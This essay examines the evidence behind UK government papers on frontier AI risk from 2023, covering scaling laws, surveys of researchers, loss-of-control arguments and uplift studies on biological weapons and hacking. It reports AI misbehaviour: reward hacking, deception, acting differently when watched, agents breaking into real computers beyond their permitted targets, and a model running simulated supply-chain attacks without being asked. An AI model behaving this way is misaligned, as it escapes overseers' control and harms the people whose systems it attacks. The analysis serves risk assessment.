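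The word "extinction" came from Sunak the next morning, when he quoted the experts' statement, though nothing in the discussion paper required him to. He justified this partly by pointing to the developers' own warnings, and he had also heard about the subject from them directly. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, quotes an official account of a meeting where he and the heads of AI companies discussed risks up to and including "existential threats". The account doesn't show who raised the subject or whether anyone changed his mind.

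In its foresight report, GO-Science had advised caution about what AI companies said. It wrote that companies need investors to believe in the power of their models, and that this was "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". Sunak's argument didn't depend entirely on the companies, since the statement he quoted came from hundreds of experts, but he did not pass on this advice or tell listeners that developers might gain from sounding worried.

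Newspapers added alarming language, such as "terrifying" in GB News and "on same scale" in The Independent. They also reported harms that Sunak had passed over. The BBC called the disruption of jobs a threat "much closer to home for many", and both PA articles reported that AI might displace workers. Computer Weekly opened its report by reassuring readers that the risks were nothing to lose sleep over.

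The charge of alarmism therefore best fits a few headlines and Sunak's choice of examples. It fits the foresight report less well and the discussion paper least. Hardly any of the coverage reported the discussion paper's most careful passages.

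## Forecasts, surveys and theory behind the claims about losing control

By October 2023 nobody had catastrophically lost control of an AI system, so DSIT relied on trends in computing, surveys of researchers, laboratory examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal, and a theoretical argument about what more capable systems might do. The charge of speculation fits the theoretical argument best. Readers can check the other evidence, but it falls well short of supporting a forecast of catastrophe.

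### Computing power and scaling laws

DSIT expected rapid progress to continue for several years, largely because developers kept using more computing power. It reported in the UK Government's discussion paper that the computing used to train AI systems had grown 55 million-fold in a decade. Spending was roughly tripling each year while the cost of computing fell by about 30 per cent, so developers could buy about four times as much computing as the year before. Better algorithms also halved the computing needed for a given result each year.

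Extra computing matters because of scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They use the amount of computing and data that went into a model to predict how well it will guess the next word. The relationship is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by about the same proportion. Before paying to train a large model, a developer can train several much smaller ones, draw a line through their results and estimate how well the large one will perform. DSIT noted that the pattern had held over many orders of magnitude, but that nobody knew how long it would continue.

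Predicting the next word is harmless in itself, so DSIT had to connect it to abilities that matter. It cited evidence that models which predict text better also tend to score better on broad sets of tests, and that the average score rises fairly predictably. Individual abilities are much harder to predict, and DSIT said nobody could reliably tell in advance which new ones a larger model would have.

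Losing control would depend on particular abilities, such as deceiving people or breaking into computers, rather than on an average test score. The scaling laws therefore gave DSIT good reason to expect better models, but little basis for predicting when, or whether, a model could escape human control.

DSIT also saw obstacles to the trend after 2030, when a single training run might cost hundreds of billions of pounds and developers might run short of good text. The calculation in a note supporting the cost figure starts with a reported $50 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and triples it each year for seven years to reach $150 billion. The correct result is about $109 billion, but the error makes little difference because one more year of tripling would take the cost past $300 billion.

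### What three surveys could show

DSIT wrote that in some surveys of published machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a more than 10 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035. This means that at least half of the respondents in those surveys gave such a chance, though someone who gives a 15 per cent chance still thinks it probably won't happen.

The statement refers to three surveys, one published in 2018 and two in 2022, with 406, 296 and 734 respondents. About 20 per cent of the people invited to the first two replied, as did 17 per cent of those invited to the third. DSIT gave these figures in a note and added that critics had objected to the third survey's low response rate.

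The difficulty with the survey is that the 734 people who replied were not a random sample of researchers. A response rate of 17 per cent implies that about 4,300 were invited and nearly 3,600 did not answer. A random sample of 734 would have been large enough. If half of it gave a particular answer, the true share among all researchers would probably be within four percentage points of that.

Suppose exactly half of the respondents, 367 people, gave human-level AI more than a 10 per cent chance by 2035. The share of all invited researchers who held that view could then be anywhere from 8.5 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply disagreed, to 91.5 per cent, if they all agreed. Narrowing this range requires some assumption about the views of those who didn't reply.

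Neither extreme is likely, but a modest difference between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to remove the majority. If 60 per cent of respondents gave more than a 10 per cent chance, and 47 per cent of non-respondents would have done so, the overall share would be just under half. Such a gap is quite plausible, because people who find the question interesting or worrying have more reason to answer it than people who think it silly.

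According to DSIT, the first two teams looked for signs of response bias and found none that were significant. DSIT added that variables they had not measured might still have caused bias. The most important of these is what the researchers who didn't respond think about future AI, which nobody can learn from their publication records.

The surveys show that hundreds of people who publish in the field, more than a fringe, took seriously the possibility of human-level AI by 2035. They don't establish that most researchers agreed. DSIT's sentence is accurate because it refers to the median respondent and says that the surveys "have been critiqued", but a hurried reader could still take it for the view of the whole field.

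The opposing claim is no better supported. DSIT stated that many, if not most, other researchers did not expect such systems within twenty years, citing one survey of natural language processing researchers and an article by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry's predictions.

GO-Science had less faith in such surveys, warning in its foresight report, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), that they use different questions and definitions and can suffer from small samples, poor design and selection bias. Surveys from 2011 to 2022 had given dates from 2040 to 2068 for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI. The experts GO-Science consulted expected the first AGI at dates from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. GO-Science said these experts were not a representative sample.

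The third survey also asked about extremely bad outcomes. Grace (2022), who summarised the results, reported median estimates of their probability of between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on the question. She also reported that 69 per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. DSIT cited the survey's dates but left out these results. This suggests that officials were not trying to frighten readers, since they omitted the most alarming figure in a source they were already citing.

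### From a wrong goal to a loss of control

Predicting when human-level AI will arrive doesn't show that it would be dangerous. DSIT's argument required a system to have both the disposition and the ability to reduce human control. The evidence about disposition began with laboratory accidents.

In one experiment that DSIT described, researchers used human feedback to train an AI system to grasp a ball. The system learned to place its claw between the ball and the camera, so that the people judging it thought it had succeeded. In another, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. It instead produced something like an antenna, which picked up signals from its surroundings. Each system found an easier way to pass its test than doing what its designers wanted, and neither needed any wish to deceive to do so.

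These cases show that AI systems can learn the wrong goal, but the argument that this could lead to a loss of control is theoretical. Many goals are easier to achieve with more resources and influence, and when people cannot interrupt. A system that consistently pursued almost any unintended goal might therefore try to reduce human control, even if nobody had given it that aim. DSIT cited a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and more recent work for the link between goals and control.

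The theory is the weakest part of the argument. It describes what a consistent, far-sighted system would have reason to do, but it doesn't show that training produces such systems. The claw that blocked the camera instead of grasping the ball had no longer-term plan. A sceptic can accept every laboratory example and still deny that these are early versions of systems that would resist their operators. DSIT wrote that future systems "may" behave in this way, and noted that some researchers doubted anyone could judge such scenarios.

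DSIT's evidence about ability was more concrete, but it showed that the models of 2023 still had major limitations. In one study, a model that expressed opinions influenced people who used it to help them write. DSIT was also concerned about autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running. No system could do this. In tests, AI agents managed some of the relevant tasks but were inconsistent even at listing the top ten stories on the BBC's news site.

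The other route to losing control, in which people gradually hand over decisions, depends less on theory, because people can rely too much on a flawed system even if it isn't hostile. DSIT cited medical algorithms that had recommended incorrect prescriptions, and a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 43 per cent of generative AI users wrongly believed that its answers were always accurate. But these examples concern particular tools that their owners can withdraw, so they don't show that a whole society could become unable to take decisions back. The academics who called the danger remote mostly ignored this route.

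### Extrapolation and missing stages

On the University of Oxford's page of reactions to the speech, Lionel Tarassenko expressed doubts about long-term risks on mathematical grounds, arguing that extrapolation is very inexact and often gives results no better than random. He did not mention the papers, but his objection applies directly to DSIT's reasoning.

The strength of Tarassenko's criticism depends on what DSIT was extrapolating. Extrapolation works best with a long, regular record or a well-understood mechanism. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they have both. Scaling laws have no settled explanation, but their record is good enough that trusting them for a few more years was reasonable. The criticism is strong against the claim that advanced systems will seek influence, because that claim had neither a long record nor a well-understood mechanism behind it.

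He wanted researchers to study data from AI already in use, including data on the dangerous behaviour occasionally seen in San Francisco's robotaxis. Teams independent of the companies would do the work, under an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). If companies would not share their data, regulation might be needed to make them do so. He hoped that learning to contain short-term risks would also help with longer-term ones.

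The IPCC assesses projections that run decades into the future, which makes it an odd model for someone who distrusts extrapolation, although physics supports those projections and nothing comparable exists for AI. The UK government agreed with part of Tarassenko's proposal, saying that investment in dealing with today's risks was likely to be good preparation for some future ones. Such investment would not cover every future risk, such as GO-Science's worry that a future system might act differently in training than in use. Studying robotaxis would not prepare anyone for that, because a faulty robotaxi doesn't behave better when engineers are watching.

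Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management at Oxford, thought fears of existential risk were misplaced. He wrote that AI was "several key development stages away" from becoming that powerful or going out of control, and he saw no credible path to sentience.

The first point is close to the papers' description of 2023 models. Besides better memory, planning and autonomy, GO-Science thought more general systems would need greater accuracy, a better understanding of the physical world and some ability to improve themselves after release. Holweg did not name his stages or estimate how long they would take, so readers can't tell whether he was describing a distant danger or one that might be a few years off.

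His point about sentience doesn't address DSIT's argument. The disposition DSIT described is a pattern of behaviour, which a system could have without being aware of anything, just as a chess program can take an opponent's queen without having feelings.

### In-context learning and emergent abilities

Harish Tayyar Madabushi had a more specific objection, based on his own experiments. It concerned emergent abilities, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On this definition, nobody can predict them by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. If useful skills can appear like this, dangerous ones might too, and a developer might discover them only after training the model.

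Tayyar Madabushi thought that a simpler explanation for most of these abilities was in-context learning, a model's capacity to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For instance, if a user gives three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, the model will supply the French. The model may seem to have acquired a new skill when the prompt has shown it what to do.

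The government cited the paper in which he and his colleagues tested this idea, *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023). They ran more than 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, using 18 models with between 60 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. To separate what a model could do unaided from what the prompt or extra training enabled, they compared results with and without examples in the prompt, and compared ordinary models with ones that had received extra training in following instructions. After allowing for these aids, they found no evidence that reasoning abilities had emerged.

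In the Science Media Centre's roundup, Tayyar Madabushi said that in-context learning, memory and skill with language together explained what the models could do and where they failed. He concluded that users could control the models and that companies could deploy them without worrying about "latent hazardous abilities" or an existential threat. He thought that making models bigger was unlikely to give them reasoning abilities or stop them making things up. He was therefore glad that Sunak would not rush to regulate.

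Both papers cited the research but used it differently. GO-Science summarised the argument fairly and said experts still disagreed about how many abilities had truly emerged. DSIT cited it as evidence that models often solve hard problems with oversimplified rules of thumb. On the dispute over emergence, DSIT cited a different critique, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which attributed many sudden jumps in ability to the way researchers score tests.

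The way a test is scored can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a test requires a five-digit answer and gives no marks unless every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, will pass 3 per cent of the questions. If it improves to 90 per cent per digit, it will pass 59 per cent.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) reviewed the dispute in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* and did not find either side clearly right. Smoother scoring removes some jumps, but others remain. For example, copies of a model that start training from different random settings can fall into two groups, one with an ability and one without it. The survey's preferred test for emergence is whether researchers can find a compact mechanism inside the model that explains the ability. Researchers have not yet applied that test to most of the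 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

Even if Tayyar Madabushi was right about the models he tested, his conclusion about existential risk doesn't follow. He explained where certain abilities came from, but that doesn't limit what people can do with them. Berti and colleagues say in-context learning improves with scale, so a larger model may learn more dangerous tasks from its prompt. GO-Science similarly wrote that the difference between true reasoning and pattern matching may matter less if the resulting ability works well on other tasks.

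Control by users isn't always reassuring either. One way DSIT says an AI system could become disposed to cause harm begins with a malicious person giving it a goal such as preserving itself. A model that reliably follows instructions would make this easier. None of his experiments examined people gradually handing over decisions to AI, which might happen even with a mediocre system if it were cheap.

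His work weakens one argument for alarm, that a larger model might suddenly turn out to have a dangerous skill that no user had asked for. This was a useful correction in 2023, when people often spoke as though size alone would produce new kinds of intelligence. It would not have undermined DSIT's case for research, because DSIT had already accepted that the interpretation of sudden jumps was disputed.

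### Acting before the evidence arrives

Nicole Wheeler, by contrast, told the Science Media Centre that "we can't afford to wait until we've seen evidence of harm". She wanted safeguards in place well before anyone was certain that superintelligence was near. She thought the UK was already behind in dealing with the concrete harms of AI and should not repeat the mistake with existential risks.

Her best example was the open release of models. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it can't add safeguards to other people's copies or track how they use them, a problem DSIT also described. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it after discovering a danger, so it can learn from some mistakes. The developer of an open model has to decide whether to release it before most of the evidence about its dangers is available.

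This is a good reason to test models before release, but Wheeler didn't say how much evidence should justify a restriction, or how to weigh that evidence against what people would lose. Without some way of deciding which unproven dangers deserve attention, the same reasoning could support precautions against almost any imaginable harm.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He and Matthew Connolly wrote the first version before the government's papers existed, in response to an editorial in the science journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with current risks.

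Suppose a precaution costs *c* and would prevent a loss of *L* that otherwise has a probability *p*. On average, the precaution is worth its cost when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, or when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. If the loss is a thousand times larger, the minimum probability that justifies the same precaution is a thousand times smaller.

Price compared AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about launching in the cold. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk nearer to one in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

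He also thought that people who dismiss a catastrophic risk need to be far surer of themselves than people who want to investigate it. Hospitals similarly treat many patients with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

Tayyar Madabushi's conclusion looks much less secure by this standard. Even if he were 95 per cent sure of his theory, there would be a 5 per cent chance that it was wrong. The chance of disaster would be lower than that, because much else would also have to go wrong. But one set of experiments on the models of 2023 can hardly justify putting the risk below one in ten million.

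Price considered the objection that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He replied that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that decision makers often have to use rough expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. This partly answers Tarassenko, but the engineers knew the seals and had data on how they behaved in the cold, whereas nobody in 2023 had examined an AI system capable of taking control.

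Another objection is that the principle would let anyone stop anything by claiming that it might destroy the world. Price answered that the probabilities people were giving for an AI disaster were far from tiny, and cited a 2021 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum. The respondents worked on long-term AI risk, so they already thought the problem was important enough to work on. His reply therefore relies on a group even less representative than the one in DSIT's surveys. Even so, a figure as low as one in ten million would have been hard to justify.

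Price's argument supports the discussion paper's conclusion better than DSIT's own wording does. DSIT set likelihood aside, whereas Price still required some likelihood, though not much. He also thought governments should deal with short-term and long-term risks together. His principle can justify paying for research and tests, which are cheap compared with the possible loss. It gives much less guidance on measures such as banning a class of models, because their cost could also be very large.

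### What later results settle

DSIT's forecast of continued progress has held up well. In 2023 it described AI agents that got stuck in loops and failed at crucial steps. By 2026 the best agents could complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours. AI has at least partly reached several of the stages that Holweg thought were missing, such as better planning and greater autonomy. Over these three years, extrapolation was a better guide than Tarassenko had suggested, although this doesn't show that it will work over twenty years.

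Some of the progress came from methods that the scaling laws do not describe. Berti and colleagues discuss a newer class of "large reasoning models" separately from ordinary language models. Developers train these models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and let them use more computing on a problem before they reply. These gains do not directly refute Tayyar Madabushi's claim that size alone was unlikely to produce reasoning, but they undermine the reassurance he drew from it, because developers could change the training as well as the size.

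Newer surveys give earlier dates but are not much easier to interpret. In the 2023 edition of the third survey that DSIT cited, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 edition. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording strongly influenced the answers.

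In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 5 per cent for most versions of the question and 10 per cent for one. AI Impacts reported in its *FAQ* that 95 per cent of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. This largely rules out the possibility that optimists or pessimists gave up halfway, but the figure doesn't cover people who never started.

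In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said she generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She speculated that such surveys attract people with less email to answer or a stronger wish to be heard, and so more junior researchers. This is a guess, but the high completion rate doesn't rule it out.

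Estimates from well-known individuals are harder still to use, because they show that serious people remain worried but don't measure the risk. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton has given 10 to 20 per cent for extinction caused by AI. Some people dismissed Hubinger's statement as marketing before Anthropic's planned sale of shares. GO-Science's warning about commercial interests still applies, but Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which is unlikely to attract investors.

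Tests of self-replication have added more direct evidence of what models can do. Researchers can divide the process into skills such as renting computing power, copying a model's files to another machine and keeping the copy running. In 2025 the government's testing institute found that leading models could do many of these steps and were improving quickly, though they struggled with others. These abilities go well beyond what DSIT reported in 2023. But a model that succeeds at separate steps in a test may not be able to complete the whole sequence while people are trying to stop it.

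There is also more evidence about disposition. Berti and colleagues describe deception, manipulation and reward hacking by advanced models. Reward hacking, a newer version of the claw trick, means getting a high score without doing the job. They also report that training a model on a narrow task, or on slightly contaminated data, can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. So the problem of unintended goals extends beyond the small systems in DSIT's examples.

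In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers without permission during security tests. These incidents weaken the claim that unsanctioned action by AI is purely hypothetical. But the agents were doing hacking exercises, so attacking something was part of their task. Going beyond the permitted targets is a failure of control, but it isn't evidence of a lasting aim to gain power.

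Once OpenAI discovered what its agents had done, it could contain them and pause some of its training, so the incidents also did not show a permanent loss of control. That would require AI systems to keep operating despite determined efforts to shut them down, which no test or disclosed incident has shown. The most worrying fact for the short term is that OpenAI found out only after the break-in happened.

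## Studies behind the claims about weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation

DSIT's claims about misuse should have been easier to support than its claims about losing control of AI, because terrorists, hackers and propagandists already existed and researchers could test whether a chatbot made them more capable. But by October 2023 hardly anyone had run such a test properly, so DSIT relied heavily on interviews, demonstrations and news stories.

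None of the scientists in the Science Media Centre's roundup that week questioned these sources, though any reader can now see faults in the notes on misuse. Gopal Ramchurn thought AI-powered misinformation could "completely disrupt democratic regimes", a stronger claim than DSIT made. Mike Cook called the talk of terrorism and chemical weapons emotive and distracting, but he was objecting to Sunak's speech. DSIT itself admitted one weakness, the lack of comparisons with web search.

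### Uplift and comparison groups

Suppose 100 people with no training in biology use a chatbot to plan a difficult experiment, and experts judge 30 of the plans workable. Whether the chatbot helped depends on how many people would have succeeded without it. If 28 out of another 100 people produce workable plans with only a search engine, the chatbot has added almost nothing, but if only five do, it has multiplied the success rate by six.

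Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group, and researchers should assign volunteers to groups at random. Otherwise the more capable volunteers might choose the chatbot, and the researchers would mistake their ability for the chatbot's help.

The comparison group also needs the tools that people already have, such as search engines. Comparing chatbot users with people who have no help would exaggerate the danger.

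Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use safer tasks that need similar skills. If the tasks are hard, few people in either group will succeed, and the study needs many volunteers to detect a difference.

### The sources on biological weapons

The passage on biological and chemical weapons in the UK Government's discussion paper has 16 notes (193 to 208). Six of them cite the same report, marked "forthcoming", by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Five of those six cite no other source.

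| Note | Claim that DSIT supported with the NTI report | Other sources in the note |
|---|---|---|
| 193 | Experts disagree about the size of the risk | None |
| 194 | Models can give tailored scientific knowledge and laboratory instructions | None |
| 196 | Models have some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments | None |
| 203 | Narrower AI tools can help engineer biological agents | Two papers |
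| 207 | Future models may make instructions more accessible and automate more science | None |
| 208 | Significant barriers remain for novel laboratory work | None |

NTI's press release, *Report Recommends New Governance Approaches and Technical Safeguards to Prevent Misuse*, shows that the report came out on 30 October 2023, the same day as President Biden's executive order on AI. That was four days after ministers announced the three papers, so journalists and scientists who commented on 26 October could not have checked these six notes without an advance copy. Later readers could check them, although the online version of the paper still called the report forthcoming after an update in April 2025.

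A more lasting weakness is the kind of evidence in the report. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and a workshop, and did not seek a consensus. Several interviewees believed that chatbots could quickly give a newcomer the understanding of an undergraduate or even a doctoral student. Others doubted that a chatbot was much more useful than a search engine or a video of someone doing the work. Such interviews are a good guide to what informed people thought, but they can't show who was right.

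DSIT also wrote that "studies have shown" that AI systems may provide instructions on acquiring biological and chemical materials. The note cites one study, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) by Soice and colleagues, who described it as "a qualitative classroom exercise". Three small groups of students with no relevant scientific background spent an hour asking chatbots about agents that could cause a pandemic.

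No group worked without chatbots, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices, so the exercise can't show what the chatbots added. The exercise was about pandemics, so it also doesn't support the part of DSIT's sentence about chemicals. Soice and colleagues were open about how informal the exercise was, and published because they found the results concerning, but DSIT's wording made the exercise sound like an established body of research.

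Another paper that DSIT cited, Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), left open whether the chatbots of the time taught people about dangerous biology better than a search engine did. Sandbrink argued that they might, because a chatbot can combine many sources, adapt its explanation to a beginner, and mention something important that the user did not know to ask about. These are good reasons to test the idea, but they don't show that it is true.

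DSIT put its own admission about web search under "Projected capabilities", after the passage on what current models could do, so a reader interested only in the models of 2023 could easily miss it. But DSIT's conclusion that those models' impact on biological and chemical risks was "still limited" did not go beyond the evidence.

### Wheeler on specialised models

Nicole Wheeler told the Science Media Centre that frontier models "currently pose less of a risk than models built for specific tasks in biology". She expected this to change as developers built models that combined scientific literature, images and biological data. She added that people were increasingly connecting AI systems to web search, other software and robots.

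The NTI report lists Wheeler as the second of its five authors, which confirms that she helped write the study behind much of the passage she praised. But she was less worried about frontier models than a reader of that passage might have expected.

Carter and colleagues give the reasons for her view. Chatbots draw on widely available text, so they were unlikely to design toxins or pathogens that scientists had not already described. Biological design tools, which developers train on data such as DNA or protein sequences, might design new ones, including some more harmful than anything in nature. But using these tools took expertise, and it was unclear whether they would ever reliably design something as complex as a pathogen. Making and testing the design would be a further obstacle.

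A chatbot might therefore help a beginner learn what experts already know, while a design tool might let a skilled group attempt something new. Wheeler ranked these two dangers by judgement, and neither she nor the NTI report measured them on a common scale.

DSIT briefly discussed the specialised tools and noted that frontier models could operate them and make them easier to use. Later developments support that point more clearly than they support Wheeler's ranking. In 2026 NTI reported steady, incremental progress in biological tools, and wrote that AI coding agents had lowered the barriers to computational biology. If a general model can run a specialised one for a beginner, it is harder to say which poses the greater risk.

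### The sources on hacking and propaganda

The passage on cyberattacks has 28 notes and draws on a much wider mix of sources. The UK Government cited preprints (papers released before peer review), its own survey of security breaches, posts by security companies, newspaper articles and a web page of test scores.

DSIT cited news reports to show that criminals had attacked a supplier of software to the National Health Service, and that a mother in Arizona had received a fake kidnapping call made with AI. News reports are good evidence that such attacks took place, but not of how common they are or how much harder they would have been without AI.

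The evidence is thinner for DSIT's claims about what AI adds. DSIT stated that AI was saving skilled attackers time, and cited two demonstrations of AI producing malicious software that changes to avoid detection. A demonstration can prove that something is possible, but to measure the time saved, researchers would have to compare experts who used AI with experts who didn't. DSIT also stated that members of hacking forums claimed to be using ChatGPT, citing Check Point, a company that sells protection against hackers. DSIT presented this only as the hackers' claim, but both the hackers and the company had reasons to make the technology sound powerful.

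Under the heading "Current Cyber Capabilities of Frontier AI", DSIT described malicious software that behaves harmlessly until it detects its intended victim. DSIT's source was a 2018 conference presentation, given four years before ChatGPT was released. The presentation isn't evidence about the frontier models of 2023, though it may show what AI can do for an attacker.

The notes on disinformation are also uneven. The best evidence came from the paper that introduced GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. People trying to tell its writing from human writing were right about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. This shows that readers may not recognise AI text, but it doesn't show that they will believe it or change their vote.

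DSIT also suggested that disinformation tailored to individuals would be more persuasive. It cited a 2023 news story about the head of OpenAI, *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*. The claim was plausible, but an experiment comparing the effects of tailored and general messages would have been a much better source.

No contributor to the Science Media Centre's roundup raised these points about the cyber and disinformation sources. Kieran Zucker came closest to disputing the facts about misuse, but he was criticising Sunak's speech. He thought Sunak had implied that language models cost too much for most people to build, when many cheap open-source tools were available.

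### A security assessment without notes

Readers could not check the sources of the security assessment, because it has no notes. The UK government did not say which of its judgements relied on intelligence and which on published research. For example, it could have based its ranking of digital risks above physical ones on secret reports about real criminals or on published papers.

Intelligence agencies have good reasons for hiding their sources. Citing an intercepted message could tell a criminal group that someone was reading its communications. But this doesn't explain the lack of references to published research. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security wrote a report on much the same subject. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI*, its researchers consulted more than 50 experts from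 government, universities, civil society and companies. They also stressed unintended harm, such as the results of trusting AI too much. So a useful assessment of these risks could be done largely in the open.

The security assessment's lack of references also affects DSIT's discussion paper, which cites only the assessment for its most confident statement about misuse. This is the general claim that frontier AI would "almost certainly" keep lowering the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. DSIT also altered the claim slightly by applying it to frontier AI. The assessment was about generative AI, which includes simple tools for cloning voices or making images.

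None of the scientists in the roundup objected to the secrecy. The assessment's probability scale and time limit partly make up for the secrecy, because readers could check later whether the predictions came true. But one outcome is weak evidence about a probability. If an event rated "unlikely" happens, the rating may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in three or four that it allowed for.

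### Trials with beginners in biology

Researchers published the first proper comparisons in early 2024. The RAND Corporation asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, randomly assigning each to use either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time. OpenAI's test of GPT-4 found no significant effect either.

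These studies had the control group that DSIT had found missing, and they tested roughly the same models it had written about. The results are consistent with its view that the models' impact was limited. But 15 teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect, and much more is needed to turn a written plan into a weapon.

The most informative test so far took place in a Massachusetts laboratory in summer 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that stood in for the skilled work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know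 who had used AI. The developers' safety filters were off, so refusals by those filters can't explain the outcome.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. They overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much AI would help them, which is a reason to be cautious about interviews like those in the NTI report.

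The trial had too few successes to rule out a large benefit from AI. The result is compatible with anything from a fall of three quarters in the success rate to a rise of about 160 per cent. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis of all the tasks combined, which they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

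As the weeks went by, participants with access to chatbots became somewhat less confident that they were helpful, while those without AI came to believe more strongly that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, perhaps because people learn manual techniques better by watching than by reading.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which supports work on biological security, funded the study by Hong and colleagues. The Forum's members may have preferred a reassuring result, but the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance, and the funders advised on the design without controlling it.

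This trial supports the security assessment's judgement that barriers such as practical skill would persist, and DSIT's similar statement about laboratory work. It does not settle DSIT's forecast about "near-future" systems, because the models were from mid-2025 and the participants were beginners working alone. It also did not test whether participants could obtain materials or set up a laboratory. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared the internet alone with the internet and ChatGPT. Only one more person succeeded with ChatGPT than without it, a difference too small to add much evidence.

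The results were very different on written and computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biosecurity questions and problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and did better than experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this does not mean the beginners had become experts.

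The models were from the same period as those in the laboratory trial, which suggests that the type of task explains much of the difference. Chatbots were very good at helping people answer questions, which supports DSIT's claim that they could provide tailored scientific knowledge. It also answers DSIT's doubt about web search fairly clearly, at least for knowledge on paper. Turning that knowledge into successful laboratory work was much harder.

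Zhang and colleagues also reported that almost 90 per cent of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the developers' safeguards. This supports the assessment's warning that safeguards varied in effectiveness. But the study was small. Ten people did all the written tests, alternating between AI and the internet alone, and another 47 worked on the computer problems.

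Some tests compare AI with something other than a web search, so they don't measure how much more AI helps people than a search would. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, compared how well models and people with doctoral-level expertise planned laboratory procedures. This measures how much the model knows, which may be more than a beginner can use. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots working alone often did better than beginners using them.

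The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a different comparison. Twenty participants wrote plans with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a rival model. Beam's developer concluded that neither model gave beginners material help, though it warned that the estimates were uncertain. Comparing two models is a sensible way to judge whether releasing one adds to the danger from the other. But it can't show whether either is more useful than a search engine, because that would need a third group with neither model.

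### Tests of hacking

Tests of cyberattacks have moved faster, partly because researchers can run them entirely on computers. In 2023 DSIT wrote that future systems might carry out attacks autonomously. In September 2026 The Next Web reported, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, that the AI Security Institute had seen an OpenAI model do this in a simulation. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they trust. The model completed such an attack without being asked to in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model.

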